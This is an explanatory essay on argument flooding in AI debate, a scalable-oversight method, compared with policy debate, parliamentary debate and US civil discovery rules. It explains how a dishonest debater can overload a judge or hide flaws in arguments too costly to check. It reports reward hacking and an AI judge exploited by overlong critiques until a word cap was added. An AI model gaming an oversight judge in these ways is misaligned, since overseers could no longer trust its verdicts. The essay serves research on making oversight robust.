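# Procedural defences against argument flooding in AI debate and adversarial oversight

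## How AI debate works and how a dishonest side can overload it

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for the supervisor to check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. The judge's verdict rewards the winner and penalises the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how limited supervisors (people or weaker AI systems) can give accurate feedback to stronger AI systems.

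AI debate has a problem familiar from bad public debates. A debater with a weak case can make more claims than the other side has time to answer, or make a claim that would take more work to refute than anyone present can do. Tournament organisers, courts and designers of computer protocols have all written rules against these tactics, but the rules usually burden honest debaters too.

### The game and the reward

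In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing. One debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers, so both may give the same one, and either may defend the truth. "Honest side" and "dishonest side" therefore describe the answer a debater defends. Experimenters often assign the sides, however, to test whether honesty wins.

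The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two people can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that one spot is a cat's green eye. Bob, who must argue that the animal is a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above and below the spot, and Bob now needs another lie to cover the first. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge, so a debater can end the game by exposing a lie about colour. In informal play the liar usually lost. Irving and colleagues treat the general claim as an empirical one that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

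Researchers mostly intend debate as a way to train AI systems, with the judge's verdict as the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.) One model played both Alice, who proposed a solution, and Bob, who criticised it, while a weaker model judged. The judge voted eight times, and each player's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Training then shifted the model towards whatever had earned more. Bob's role is to make the reward accurate, so developers would keep only Alice's opening answer after training, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a plain-language post of the same title.

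Training on verdicts makes flooding more worrying than it is among people. A human debater has to think of the tactic and be willing to use it, but if a model wins with a long or confusing argument it produced by chance, training will make such arguments more common.

### One path down the argument tree

The full justification for an answer is usually a tree in which subclaims support each claim, down to statements the judge can settle alone. The tree may be far too large to write out, but in the 2018 protocol the debaters follow only a single path through it.

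Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They don't list other considerations, such as the beaches or the February weather, because each must rebut the other's last statement. A debater who switches to a new answer instead, as Alice would by proposing Hawaii, loses. The debate ends when one debater has no reply that could change the judge's mind, and the judge decides based on the arguments that still stand.

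Irving and colleagues give a more exact example, counting prime numbers, which is easiest to follow with a small range. There are six primes below 16, but Alice says there are seven. She must say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are four below 8 and two from 8 to 15, so she has to inflate one of them. She claims four and three. Bob disputes the upper half, so Alice splits it, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second group, and she claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob disputes 14–15, and Alice has to name the prime. She names 15, which the judge finds is divisible by three. Four splits have reduced sixteen numbers to one. A million numbers would take twenty splits, and the judge would still only check that each pair of figures adds up and test one number at the end.

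This rule already removes most of the advantage of flooding by volume. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a claim with 24 subclaims, each of those with 24 more, and each of those with another 24. The bottom of the tree then has 13,824 statements, and the judge settles only one of them. The honest side can ignore the others, because a debater vouches for every part of an argument they offer and loses if a single flaw is demonstrated. Each extra false claim therefore gives the honest side another flaw it could expose. In competitive debating, by contrast, judges penalise a debater who leaves arguments unanswered, as Irving and colleagues point out.

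The rule suits arguments that need all their parts. It works less well for arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence, because refuting one of ten weak reasons leaves nine. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that a weak point counts as refuted only if the debater overstated that confidence, but they thought experiments were needed to show whether people can judge such debates. They also expected some judges to find the rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one dull one, and Alice shows that the dull one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

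Theorists describe a working set of rules as complete, meaning that an honest side with a correct claim can win, and sound, meaning that a dishonest side with a wrong claim can be beaten. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) states both properties for its own protocol. If Alice's claim is right, she can always win by breaking it down honestly, whatever Bob does. If it is wrong, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the prescribed steps. Either property is trivial to get without the other, since a judge could accept every claim to get completeness or reject every claim to get soundness.

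For the 2018 protocol, Irving and colleagues proved that perfect play gives the right answer in an idealised setting, with an efficient and error-free algorithm *H* in place of the human judge. In a debate of two moves about a question *q*, Alice wins if she has a statement *x* that survives every reply *y*:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. An efficient judge who only checks one debater's proof can answer questions in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, checkable proofs. Computer scientists generally believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

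Perfect play is a strong assumption, though, because the proof gives the debaters unlimited computation. In the prime-counting debate, an honest Alice must know the exact count before she opens, and Bob must know the count in each half. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of *n* binary digits, or about 10^30 steps for 200 digits. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later identified this as the framework's limitation, because the honest strategy may have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Following a single path saves the judge from examining a large tree, but it does not help an honest debater who cannot tell which branch to take.

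### Flooding by volume

Flooding by volume is popularly called the Gish gallop. Eugenie Scott, an anthropologist who directed the US National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, named it after the creationist Duane Gish. In *Confronting Creationism*, Scott (2004) called him the technique's "most avid practitioner".

Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, first described the tactic at events where a creationist could talk for 45 minutes or an hour. In one of her examples, the speaker needs only one sentence to claim that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The opponent then has to explain that Gould was writing about the speed of evolution, not whether it happened, and that a scientist's fame doesn't settle the matter anyway. A debater who answers several such points still leaves the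 audience thinking "Yeah, but..." about whichever point went unanswered. The claims need not be false. In a 2023 remark that NCSE reproduced, Scott spoke of information "accurate or not" that an opponent cannot refute in the time available. She was writing as a campaigner with long experience of these events and gives no counts, so her essay is good evidence that the tactic exists but weaker evidence of how often it wins.

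Suppose a claim takes 20 seconds to make and 60 seconds to rebut, and each side has 8 minutes. If the dishonest side makes 24 claims, the honest side can rebut only 8, leaving 16 unanswered. Doubling each side's time to 16 minutes doubles the number of unanswered claims to 32. In general, if a claim takes *a* seconds, a rebuttal takes *b* seconds, and each side has *T* seconds, the number left unanswered is *T/a − T/b*, which grows in proportion to *T*. To close the gap in the 8-minute debate, the organiser would have to give the honest side 24 minutes or cut the dishonest side to 2 minutes and 40 seconds, but the organiser doesn't know which side is honest.

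Scott's remedy was a series of short exchanges on narrow topics, with ten minutes for one speaker, five for the reply and two for a last word, before the speakers swapped roles. At the invented rates, the short turns would not help, because ten minutes allow 30 claims and five minutes allow only 5 rebuttals. If her format works, it must be because the topics are narrow. Perhaps claims on one topic tend to share a mistake, so one rebuttal can answer several of them.

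The effect of the 16 unanswered claims depends on how the judge treats silence. If silence counts as agreement, the honest side has conceded 16 points and probably loses, even though it refuted every claim it answered. If the judge ignores unanswered claims, flooding gains nothing, but a dishonest opponent can remove the honest side's best points by not answering them. Under the 2018 rule, a side loses if one of its claims is refuted, so the honest side needs only one of its eight minutes. But an honest speaker who makes 24 claims and gets one wrong can also lose.

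The judge might also treat the eight rebuttals as a sample of all 24 claims, so that eight successful refutations out of eight would count heavily against the rest. But the honest side chose which claims to attack, presumably the weakest, so the refutations are weak evidence about the other 16. Choosing the eight at random would be more informative. If half the 24 claims are false, the chance that all eight picks are true is below one in a thousand, but if only one is false, the picks will miss it two times in three.

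### Claims too costly to check

The honest side in the invented debate could have answered every claim if it had had enough time. Scott came to recommend written exchanges on the internet, where time and space are unlimited. That is sensible advice for dealing with a large number of claims, but it doesn't help a debater who cannot find the flaw in an argument.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* gives a simplified example using RSA-2048, a very large number that its makers formed by multiplying two primes and published as a factoring challenge. A quick mathematical test proves that it has prime factors smaller than itself. A dishonest debater denies this and splits the denial into two claims, that there is no such factor below some number *X* and that there is none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but reliably knowing which would amount to factoring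 the number, so more debating time doesn't help. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this case would defeat a real debate, but in their 2020 experiments with human debaters they encountered obfuscated arguments that were less artificial, in which neither side could find the error.

The single-path rule is a weak defence here because it relies on the honest side to choose the branch. If a tree splits in two at each of 20 levels and has one false statement at the bottom, an honest side that has to guess at every split reaches that statement about once in a million debates. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the earlier hope for debate had been "overly optimistic", and that when the honest side has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only the conclusions that side has enough computing power to verify.

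A flood of arguments uses up the opponent's speaking time and a hidden flaw uses up the opponent's computation, but a debater can also overload the judge's attention, which requires different remedies. Irving and colleagues imagine two such cases. In one, a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long comes down to one lemma in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. In the other, a debate contains 100 statements, but the judge can hold only three in mind at once. The judge might be able to check each step separately but not follow the whole argument. Because human time is also expensive, they suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates.

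Kenton and colleagues saw something similar happen to their AI judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won on almost all prompts, because the judge was biased towards long answers. A cap of up to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding it, stopped this. It also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors properly, which they consider a real loss. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the cap applied only to the text the judge could see, not to Bob's private reasoning. It therefore reduced the amount of reading but not the work of finding a flaw.

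### Kinds of defence

The simplest defence is to limit the quantity of argument with a word cap, a page limit or a clock. This works against volume, but it also hurts an honest side that needs a long argument to make its case. It does little against a claim that takes too much work to check, since one short claim like this may be enough to overload the debate.

Other rules attach a fee or a fine to claims, or require a bond that a party forfeits if its claim turns out to be false. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater in their human debates could keep steering back to the same question, so they deducted a little of a debater's score in exchange for choosing where the debate went next. A deduction like this applies whether or not a claim is true, so it also affects honest debaters. A penalty for false claims spares honest debaters in principle, but it deters dishonest ones only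 if somebody can show that a claim is false.

Rules on who must prove what determine how those 16 unanswered claims are treated. They can count silence as a concession, or they can require the speaker to support a claim before anyone has to answer it. Checking a sample takes less work than answering or reading everything, and it works when errors are numerous. But a small sample will nearly always miss a single error among thousands of steps, even when that error is enough to make the conclusion false.

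The remaining approach restricts the form of an argument. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob can win by showing that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in her subclaims. Alice therefore has to offer arguments whose conclusion can be false only if enough subclaims are false for a sample to include one. An honest debater whose only good argument depends on one delicate step cannot use it under this rule.

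## Fast speech and unanswered arguments in competitive policy debate

Policy debate is a contest between teams of two in American high schools and colleges. The affirmative team proposes a policy that fits the year's topic, the negative team argues against it, and a judge picks the winner. Many debaters speak so fast that an untrained listener cannot follow them. They call this spreading, a blend of "speed" and "reading". Eisenstadt (2021), who defends the practice, defines it as giving as many arguments as possible within the time limits. Spreading is therefore a form of flooding by volume, under rules that give both teams equal time.

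Teams argue for the topic in some rounds and against it in others, so neither team is the honest side in the sense used for AI debate, and there is no independent way to know which team should have won. Policy debate is therefore good evidence of how debaters respond to a rule, but not of how often the correct side wins.

### The speech order and the dropped argument

Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025), each of the four debaters gives an eight-minute constructive speech, which builds the team's case, and later a five-minute rebuttal. After each constructive speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes. Each team has eight minutes of preparation time to use between speeches. The affirmative speaks first and last, and each team's speeches total 26 minutes.

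The judge and the debaters keep notes called a flow. Each speech has its own column, and the note-taker writes each answer beside the argument it addresses. A blank space beside an argument shows that the opposing team dropped it, meaning they did not answer it, and by convention the judge treats it as conceded. An article in the magazine America that criticised high school debate described such arguments as conceded "no matter how inane" they were.

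This convention comes from judging practice. The association's rules for policy debate cover such things as the topic, speech times and laptop use, but not how a judge should treat an unanswered argument. Judges don't all agree either, and *Standards For Judging Refutation in Intercollegiate Debate*, a thesis based on a survey of judges, starts from the premise that they have no universally accepted standard. The usual reason for the convention is fairness, because a judge who counts an answer the debaters missed is in effect helping one of the teams.

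A team can concede an argument and still win the debate. If the negative says a plan would cost ten million dollars and the affirmative doesn't reply, the judge accepts the figure but may still think the plan is worth it. Debaters therefore have a reason to attach enormous consequences to small claims. In a passage from Ben Lerner's novel *The Topeka School*, reproduced in The 3NR's *Why Do Debaters Speak So Fast* (2020), a debater reads evidence at 340 words per minute that a plan will overburden family courts and so lead to catastrophe. An affirmative team that did not answer this argument would concede the catastrophe as well.

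### Why equal time rewards speed

Suppose an argument takes 80 words and an answer takes 120. At 200 words per minute, the negative can make 20 arguments in eight minutes. The affirmative has time for 13 answers in its next speech, so it drops seven arguments. If the negative speeds up to 350 words per minute and the affirmative doesn't, the negative makes 35 arguments and the affirmative drops 22. The affirmative can cut this to 12 by speaking just as fast. Both teams therefore have a reason to speed up, but the affirmative still drops more arguments than when both spoke slowly. Speeding up both teams has the same effect as lengthening both speeches in the earlier Gish gallop example.

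The order of speeches adds to the pressure on the affirmative. Only a cross-examination separates the negative's second constructive speech from its first rebuttal, so the negative gets 13 minutes of speaking time before the affirmative replies. The affirmative then has five minutes to answer whatever still matters.

A negative team can also decide which arguments matter after hearing the answers. Cheshier, who directed debate at Georgia State University, wrote in a 2003 advice column for high school debaters that a fast opponent may open with ten positions and then abandon all but those the other team answered least well. This makes even a bad argument worth making, because the other team must spend time answering it and the negative can drop it later. Unlike in the 2018 AI debate protocol, a refuted claim in policy debate usually drops out instead of losing its side the debate.

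The affirmative has one way to stop the negative from safely dropping an argument. If the negative says a plan will cause a recession, the affirmative can reply that the plan will prevent one, which debaters call a turn. The negative then can't simply abandon the recession argument, because leaving the turn unanswered would concede that the plan prevents a recession. The convention that rewards flooding then works against the team that did it, but only where the affirmative can make a turn.

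Cheshier thought slower teams often blamed speed for losses that had other causes. A team that normally faces five or six major arguments may have to answer fifteen, which exposes poor preparation. He advised such teams to give their four best answers instead of all fifteen they had prepared, and to answer related arguments together. But he accepted that some opponents gain "a very real tactical advantage by speaking unclearly".

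### How fast debaters became

The 3NR's *Debaters Have Been Criticized For Speaking Too Fast For Over 100 Years* (2020) traces complaints about fast debaters to a 1918 article by Charles Lindsley of the University of Minnesota. Sounding Out!'s *Easy Listening* (2012) reports a popular story that David Seikel and Mike Miller of the University of Houston invented spreading, or very fast speech, in the late 1960s, though Miller said the practice was a couple of years older.

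The best figures on speaking speed come from the National Debate Tournament, a college championship. Southworth's short 1996 history, *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate*, reports that speakers exceeded 200 words per minute in 1949 and reached 318 in 1990. He gives no sample sizes, so the figures are better evidence that debaters got faster than of how fast a typical debater spoke.

Southworth also counted the quotations that teams read aloud as evidence. In the 1969 final, Houston's Seikel and Miller read 30 and lost to Harvard, which read 32. Southworth remembered that debate as "fast" and "furious". Each team in the 1973 final read about twice as many, and the two teams in the 1984 final read 192 between them. Two of the 1984 rebuttals contained 26 quotations, more than all the speeches in the 1949 final. These counts come from single debates between the best teams, but the increase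 is too large to be an accident of which finals he chose.

Faster speech explains only part of the increase in quotations. By Southworth's figures, debaters in 1990 spoke about 1.6 times as fast as in 1949 but read seven times as many quotations. They must have used shorter quotations, spent much less time on their own explanations, or both.

The more recent numbers are estimates by people involved in debate. Glen Frappier, the director of debate at Gonzaga University, told The Spokesman-Review during the 2025 national tournament that speakers were "probably talking at 350 words per minute". A debater's account in the USC Digital Folklore Archives gives 300 to 400. Cheshier, however, wrote in 2003 that debate was no faster than twenty years earlier. Speeds may have levelled off once debaters approached the limits of intelligible speech, but these estimates are too rough to confirm this.

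### What judges can follow

Ordinary listeners prefer much slower speech. *A Correlational Study of Listening Rate* summarises earlier experiments, including one by Hutton in which listeners preferred 163 words per minute. In another, Foulke and Sticht let 100 college students adjust the speed of a moderately difficult recording, and the students chose an average of 207 words per minute. Sounding Out! gives a similar figure, about 210, as the threshold for passive comprehension. Foulke and Sticht measured preference, though, and people can often understand faster speech than they would choose.

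College debate judges are a different audience, since most have debated or coached. According to an account in the USC archives, they have trained themselves to follow spreading, and debaters send them the documents so they can read along. Debaters also slow down for the parts they wrote themselves. Judges therefore plausibly follow much more than an outsider would, but the account comes from inside the activity, and we can't tell from it how many arguments they miss. Cheshier assumed they miss some. In one of his examples, a debater can't make out an opponent's second and third responses, while the judge hears those two but misses the fourth and fifth.

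The link between speed and winning is also less certain than debaters assume. One group of researchers predicted that tournament success would go with fast speech, large amounts of evidence and heavy use of jargon, but their data supported none of these predictions. This is evidence against a simple rule that the faster team wins, but it doesn't show that speed is useless. If every serious competitor is already fast, the remaining differences in speed may matter little, yet a team may still have to speak quickly to keep up.

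### The case for and against fast debate

Defenders say that speed lets debaters test more ideas in the same time. *Spreading*, a lesson from an open high school curriculum, says that fast speech allows more arguments and more in-depth debates, provided that the judge can still understand the speaker. It recommends 15 to 20 minutes of drills a day. Eisenstadt also defends fast speech as an "auditory shield" that lets students try out beliefs and arguments without an outside audience, because the public can't follow the debate.

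Critics object to the same barrier. Corbit (2017), in a dissertation on how judges decide college debates, reports that many scholars consider the activity closed to outsiders and no longer educational. Southworth thought coaches from the 1940s, who had complained about assertions without proof, would admire later debaters' research but not their communication skills.

These are mostly disagreements about what debate is for, and the speaking-rate figures can't settle them. The argument from depth also relies on an expert judge. A judge who has coached the topic all year may be able to compare fifteen arguments delivered at 350 words per minute, but the same number could leave the weaker judge of an AI debate with little idea which ones matter.

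### Rules against flooding

Judges usually refuse to count new arguments in the rebuttals. Without this restriction, the last speaker could save a false claim for the end, when nobody can answer it. But the restriction doesn't limit how many arguments a team makes in its constructive speeches, and it makes a dropped argument harder to recover from. If the affirmative runs out of time to answer an argument in its second constructive speech, the judge may reject a rebuttal answer as new. An honest side that needed a few more minutes to find the right answer would lose the chance to use it.

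Evidence rules deal with false quotations. The National Speech & Debate Association requires debaters to supply the original source on request, and treats evidence as non-existent if they can't. It also prohibits distortion, which is adding or deleting words in a way that changes the author's conclusion, and clipping, which is claiming to have read all of a passage after skipping parts of it. If a debater formally alleges one of these violations, the round stops and the judge rules on the allegation. The accused team loses if the judge upholds it. Otherwise, the accuser loses.

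This deters frivolous accusations, but it can protect a team that cheats in a debate it is losing. Suppose the honest side has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it ignores a suspicious quotation. It should make a formal allegation only if it is more than 70 per cent sure that the judge will agree. A team with almost no chance of winning, however, has little to lose by making an allegation. Debaters can also criticise evidence informally without stopping the round, but this uses their speaking time like any other argument.

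College debate had severe penalties for distorted or fabricated evidence by the 1970s. Keeshan (1979) describes a code under which the judge gave the team a loss and the speaker zero points. The code also allowed public censure and a ban from the National Debate Tournament, but nobody had ever used that procedure. Evidence rules don't prevent most flooding, because a weak argument with a genuine quotation complies with them. So does a bare assertion, which the association treats as the student's opinion.

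A judge could instead ignore whatever was too fast to follow. The University of Lynchburg's *Competitive Tournament Events* has a stronger rule for a college version of Lincoln-Douglas, a one-on-one debate format. It encourages judges to warn a debater who speaks too quickly and, if the debater doesn't slow down, to give them the loss even if they would otherwise have won. Both debaters can lose this way. It also says people should report judges who encourage rapid speech, which suggests the organisers didn't expect every judge to cooperate.

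Cheshier believed that the vast majority of policy debate judges would not vote against a team merely for being fast. He called the result a "tragedy of the commons", because each debater gains from speeding up and no individual judge gains much from trying to stop it. A debater who spends twenty seconds complaining about speed could have used that time to answer another argument. He suggested that debaters openly tell the judge an argument was incomprehensible and refuse to answer it, but he had never seen a student dare to. Teams at the college championship also rank judges by preference, so a judge who penalises speed may judge fewer important debates.

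Many policy teams use shared websites to post the positions they have already argued, so that later opponents can prepare. This disclosure reduces surprise and lets opponents do some of their research before the round. It helps much less against a large number of arguments, because opponents must still read their prepared answers aloud before time runs out.

Sharing documents during the round may even have increased speaking speed. The debater in the USC archives explains that a speaker can go faster when everyone has the text, because people read more quickly than they listen. Southworth described a similar effect among judges. When he debated in the 1960s, judges didn't read evidence after the round, but by 1975 virtually all of them did, and he thought this encouraged debaters to present more of it. That is his opinion, and faster speech and better research tools, which came in over the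 same decades, may also have contributed. In oversight, too, giving a judge more capacity to check arguments may lead debaters to supply more of them.

### Formats meant to be slower

The association has also added formats that members of the public could judge. In 1980 it adopted Lincoln-Douglas, in which individuals debate questions of value. In the early 2000s it added Public Forum, a format for teams of two, to slow speakers down. In both formats, each side speaks for half as long as in policy debate, and the difference between the length of a speech and the time available to answer it is smaller.

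| Format | Total speaking time for each side | Tightest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 26 minutes | 5 minutes to answer 13 |
| Lincoln-Douglas | 13 minutes | 3 minutes to answer 6 |
| Public Forum | 13 minutes | 2 minutes to answer 3 |

Short speeches leave room for fewer arguments, but they don't remove the reason to speak quickly. The association's current rules for these two formats set no maximum speaking rate and don't tell judges to disregard weak arguments that nobody answered.

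Gaffer's *The National 'Snapshot' of Lincoln-Douglas Debate* compiled the preferences that judges stated at the national tournaments of 1995, 1998 and 1999. More than half chose the middle of a five-point scale for speaking rate, which Gaffer noted could mean either that they wanted moderate speed or that they would accept any speed. Their preference was clearer on the "burden of clash", the duty to respond directly to the other side's arguments, for which 79 per cent chose one of the top two points. Debaters who expected such judges had good reason to answer every argument. By 2018 spreading was customary at Lincoln-Douglas events as well.

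There is much less evidence about Public Forum. In *A Stand Against Spreading in Debate*, a student describes opponents who spoke too fast for the student to take notes and read more points than the other team could cover. We can't tell from one account how common this is, only that the format didn't prevent it. In 2016 the association introduced another format, Big Questions, and this time the rules explicitly asked for a conversational speaking speed.

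### Judging without automatic concessions

British Parliamentary debate, the format of the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), uses a different judging standard. Two teams of two argue each side, and the judges rank all four teams. The WUDC (2023) *Debating and Judging Manual* asks judges to imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter", an open-minded person who follows the news but has no specialist knowledge. It lists "the number of arguments the speaker makes" among the things that don't matter in themselves. It also says that seriously implausible claims "provide weak, if any, support for an argument".

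An absurd claim therefore gains little from an opponent's silence. Silence can still hurt the opponent when the claim is plausible, because judges consider how well each argument withstood the responses to it. Quantity also matters, since WUDC tells judges that an argument's persuasiveness depends on the number of plausible reasons behind it. The final opposition speaker may not introduce new arguments, and speakers get no credit for words the judges can't understand.

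This standard works best against claims that an ordinary person would recognise as silly. WUDC tells judges to avoid using specialist knowledge, and gives the details of Iraqi troop movements as an example of what an ordinary voter probably wouldn't know. If a dishonest team invents such a detail and nobody challenges it, even a judge who knows it is false is supposed to ignore that knowledge. A team that wants to flood the debate therefore needs plausible falsehoods, which are harder to produce than absurd ones but also harder to notice.

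If WUDC debaters speak more slowly, the judging standard is not the only reason. Teams learn their topic only 15 minutes before the debate and normally prepare without the internet, so they cannot assemble the large collections of quotations that policy debaters build over a year.

The main disadvantage for an honest side is that a true claim may sound implausible. In policy debate, a team can win on a surprising claim if the opponents have no answer, whatever the judge believed beforehand. A British Parliamentary judge may give the same claim little weight. AI debate would often involve true claims that surprise the judge.

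## Limits on filings, discovery and trial time in United States civil courts

Before trial in a United States civil case, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, a process called discovery, so even a weak claim can be expensive to defend against. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in the federal trial courts, therefore limit what parties may file and demand. U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* gives the rules' purpose as the "just, speedy, and inexpensive determination" of every case. A judge can relax most of these limits when a case needs more, which makes them more flexible than a tournament clock.

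Suppose a small bakery sues three flour mills, claiming that they secretly agreed to raise prices. The bakery knows only that all three raised prices in the same week. An agreement would be illegal, but a mill may lawfully copy a rival's price. Any proof of an agreement is in the mills' emails and their managers' memories.

### Getting past the complaint

The bakery begins by filing a complaint, which under Rule 8 must contain a "short and plain statement of the claim". If the mills' answer doesn't deny an allegation, they generally admit it, much like a dropped argument in a debate. But a denial takes only a few words, so it is hard for the bakery to win by making more allegations than the mills can answer.

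The mills can first ask the judge to dismiss the complaint. The judge assumes that the facts it alleges are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Under a 1957 decision, *Conley v. Gibson*, judges were supposed to dismiss a complaint only if it was clear that the plaintiff could not prove any set of facts that would entitle it to win. Read literally, that rule would let the bakery proceed just by asserting a conspiracy.

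The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned that wording in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). Two customers had sued the four large regional telephone companies on behalf of at least 90 per cent of the country's local telephone and internet subscribers. They alleged that the companies had conspired to obstruct new competitors and stay out of each other's territories, and they based this on the companies having behaved alike. The Court thought each company had its own reasons to behave that way. It required a complaint to allege enough facts to make an agreement plausible, meaning enough to create a reasonable expectation that discovery would turn up evidence of one. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that an agreement is probable, and a judge must let a plausible complaint proceed even if the judge doubts that the plaintiff will prove the facts.

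The main reason for this test was the cost of discovery. The U.S. Supreme Court cited a report that discovery can account for 90 per cent of litigation costs in cases that use it actively, and feared that defendants would settle weak claims to avoid that expense. If the bakery demands $10 million and has a 1 per cent chance of winning, the mills' expected loss at trial is $100,000. But if their defence would cost $2 million, they save money by settling for anything below $2.1 million, so the bakery could profit from a claim that is almost certainly false.

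Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought trial judges could control these costs by managing discovery carefully. The majority replied by quoting Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote that the official supervising discovery "always knows less than the parties", and so can't tell whether a demand will produce useful evidence or only impose costs. The judge in an AI debate has the same difficulty, probably to a greater degree.

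*Can We Learn Anything About Pleading Changes?* (2015) explains that *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) extended the plausibility test to all civil actions. The Court said that judges need not accept legal conclusions as true, and that a plaintiff who offers only conclusions cannot proceed to discovery (reprinted in the *Iqbal Part IV.A casebook supplement*). The judge in the bakery's case would therefore disregard the bare statement that the mills conspired and consider only the price rises. These might not be enough, since each mill could have copied the others. The bakery would have a better case if all three mills had adopted the same complicated and unprecedented pricing formula on the same day for no apparent reason. Both sides in *Twombly* agreed that facts like these would be enough.

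The test mainly protects the opponent. A judge can't waive it, but can let the plaintiff file an improved complaint.

### Complaints that hide the claim

A complaint may contain plausible facts but arrange them so badly that nobody can tell which facts support which claim. Lawyers call this a shotgun pleading. In *Christopher J. Weiland v. Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office* (2015), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reviewed more than sixty of its own published decisions on such complaints.

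The most common type of shotgun pleading has several counts, or separate legal claims, each of which repeats all the earlier ones. If a complaint has ten counts with five new paragraphs each, a defendant who reads every count as written must consider 275 paragraphs instead of 50. The other three types contain masses of vague or irrelevant facts, combine several claims in one count, or accuse several defendants without specifying what each did. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) still uses these four categories.

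Weiland alleged that two sheriff's deputies had shot, tasered and beaten him in his bedroom without warning, then invented a story to justify it. Each count of his complaint repeated the same 49 introductory paragraphs, and the trial court dismissed his federal claims partly for that reason. The Eleventh Circuit held that the trial court should not have dismissed the two counts against the deputies on that ground. The paragraphs were under descriptive headings, and thirteen of them clearly described the shooting and its aftermath. The trial judge had remarked that the facts amounted to valid claims, and so evidently understood them. The appeals court reserved dismissal on this ground for complaints where it is "virtually impossible" to match the facts to the claims.

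The rule protects defendants, who need to know what to answer, and judges, because shotgun pleadings "waste judicial resources" (Eleventh Circuit, 2024). A court normally gives the plaintiff a chance to rewrite the complaint. In *Barmapov*, another Eleventh Circuit case, the trial court dismissed the complaint permanently only after the plaintiff had failed to follow specific instructions for fixing it. An honest but disorganised plaintiff therefore gets a second chance that a debater with an eight-minute speech doesn't have.

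### Limits on discovery

If the bakery's complaint survives, it can send the mills interrogatories, which are written questions they must answer under oath. The current rule, reproduced in Crushendo's *FRCP 33 Interrogatories*, lets each party send any other party up to 25, counting separate subparts. The practice guide *Interrogatories* describes a Kansas case where a party sent seven questions with 117 subparts. The court found that this exceeded the limit and excused the other party from answering.

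The limit applies to each pair of parties, so the total number of questions allowed grows quickly as parties join the case. One bakery can send three mills 75 questions in total, but ten bakeries suing together could send them 750. A judge can prevent this by treating parties with the same interests as one party. The judge can also allow more questions, or the parties can agree to more.

The bakery can also take depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. Rule 30 allows each side ten depositions without the judge's permission or the other side's agreement. Each may last one day of seven hours, according to Crushendo's *Rule 30*, so a side can question witnesses for up to 70 hours. A judge must allow extra time if it is needed to question a witness fairly. Amendments that took effect in December 2025 changed other rules, according to U.S. Courts, but not the limits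 on interrogatories and depositions.

A party can also send requests for admission, which ask its opponent to admit that particular statements are true. If the opponent doesn't respond within 30 days, the court normally treats the statements as admitted. The national rules don't limit the number of requests, so a party could send hundreds and hope that its opponent misses one. Some districts have added their own limits. A judge can also let a party withdraw an accidental admission if this would help the court decide the real dispute and wouldn't unfairly harm the other side.

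Numerical limits do little about a single demand that is very expensive to meet, such as a request for every email about flour prices in ten years. Since December 2015, Rule 26 has limited discovery to information that is relevant and "proportional to the needs of the case". A judge considers how much is at stake, how important the issues and the requested information are, what resources each party has, whether the likely benefit justifies the burden, and which side has access to the information. Most of these considerations were already in the rules as reasons for a judge to restrict discovery. The 2015 change made them part of the definition of what a party may demand, and added access to information as a new consideration.

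If searching ten years of email would cost $400,000 and the bakery lost $50,000, the judge could limit the search to the sales managers' messages from the month before the price rise. This protects the mills from an excessive demand without denying the bakery its best evidence. But the judge has to guess where that evidence is, and Easterbrook doubted that judges could do this.

### Burying a document

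The party answering a discovery request can also flood its opponent with documents. Suppose the mills hand over 200,000 documents, and only one email among them proves the agreement. At 50 documents an hour, the bakery's lawyers would need 4,000 hours to read them all.

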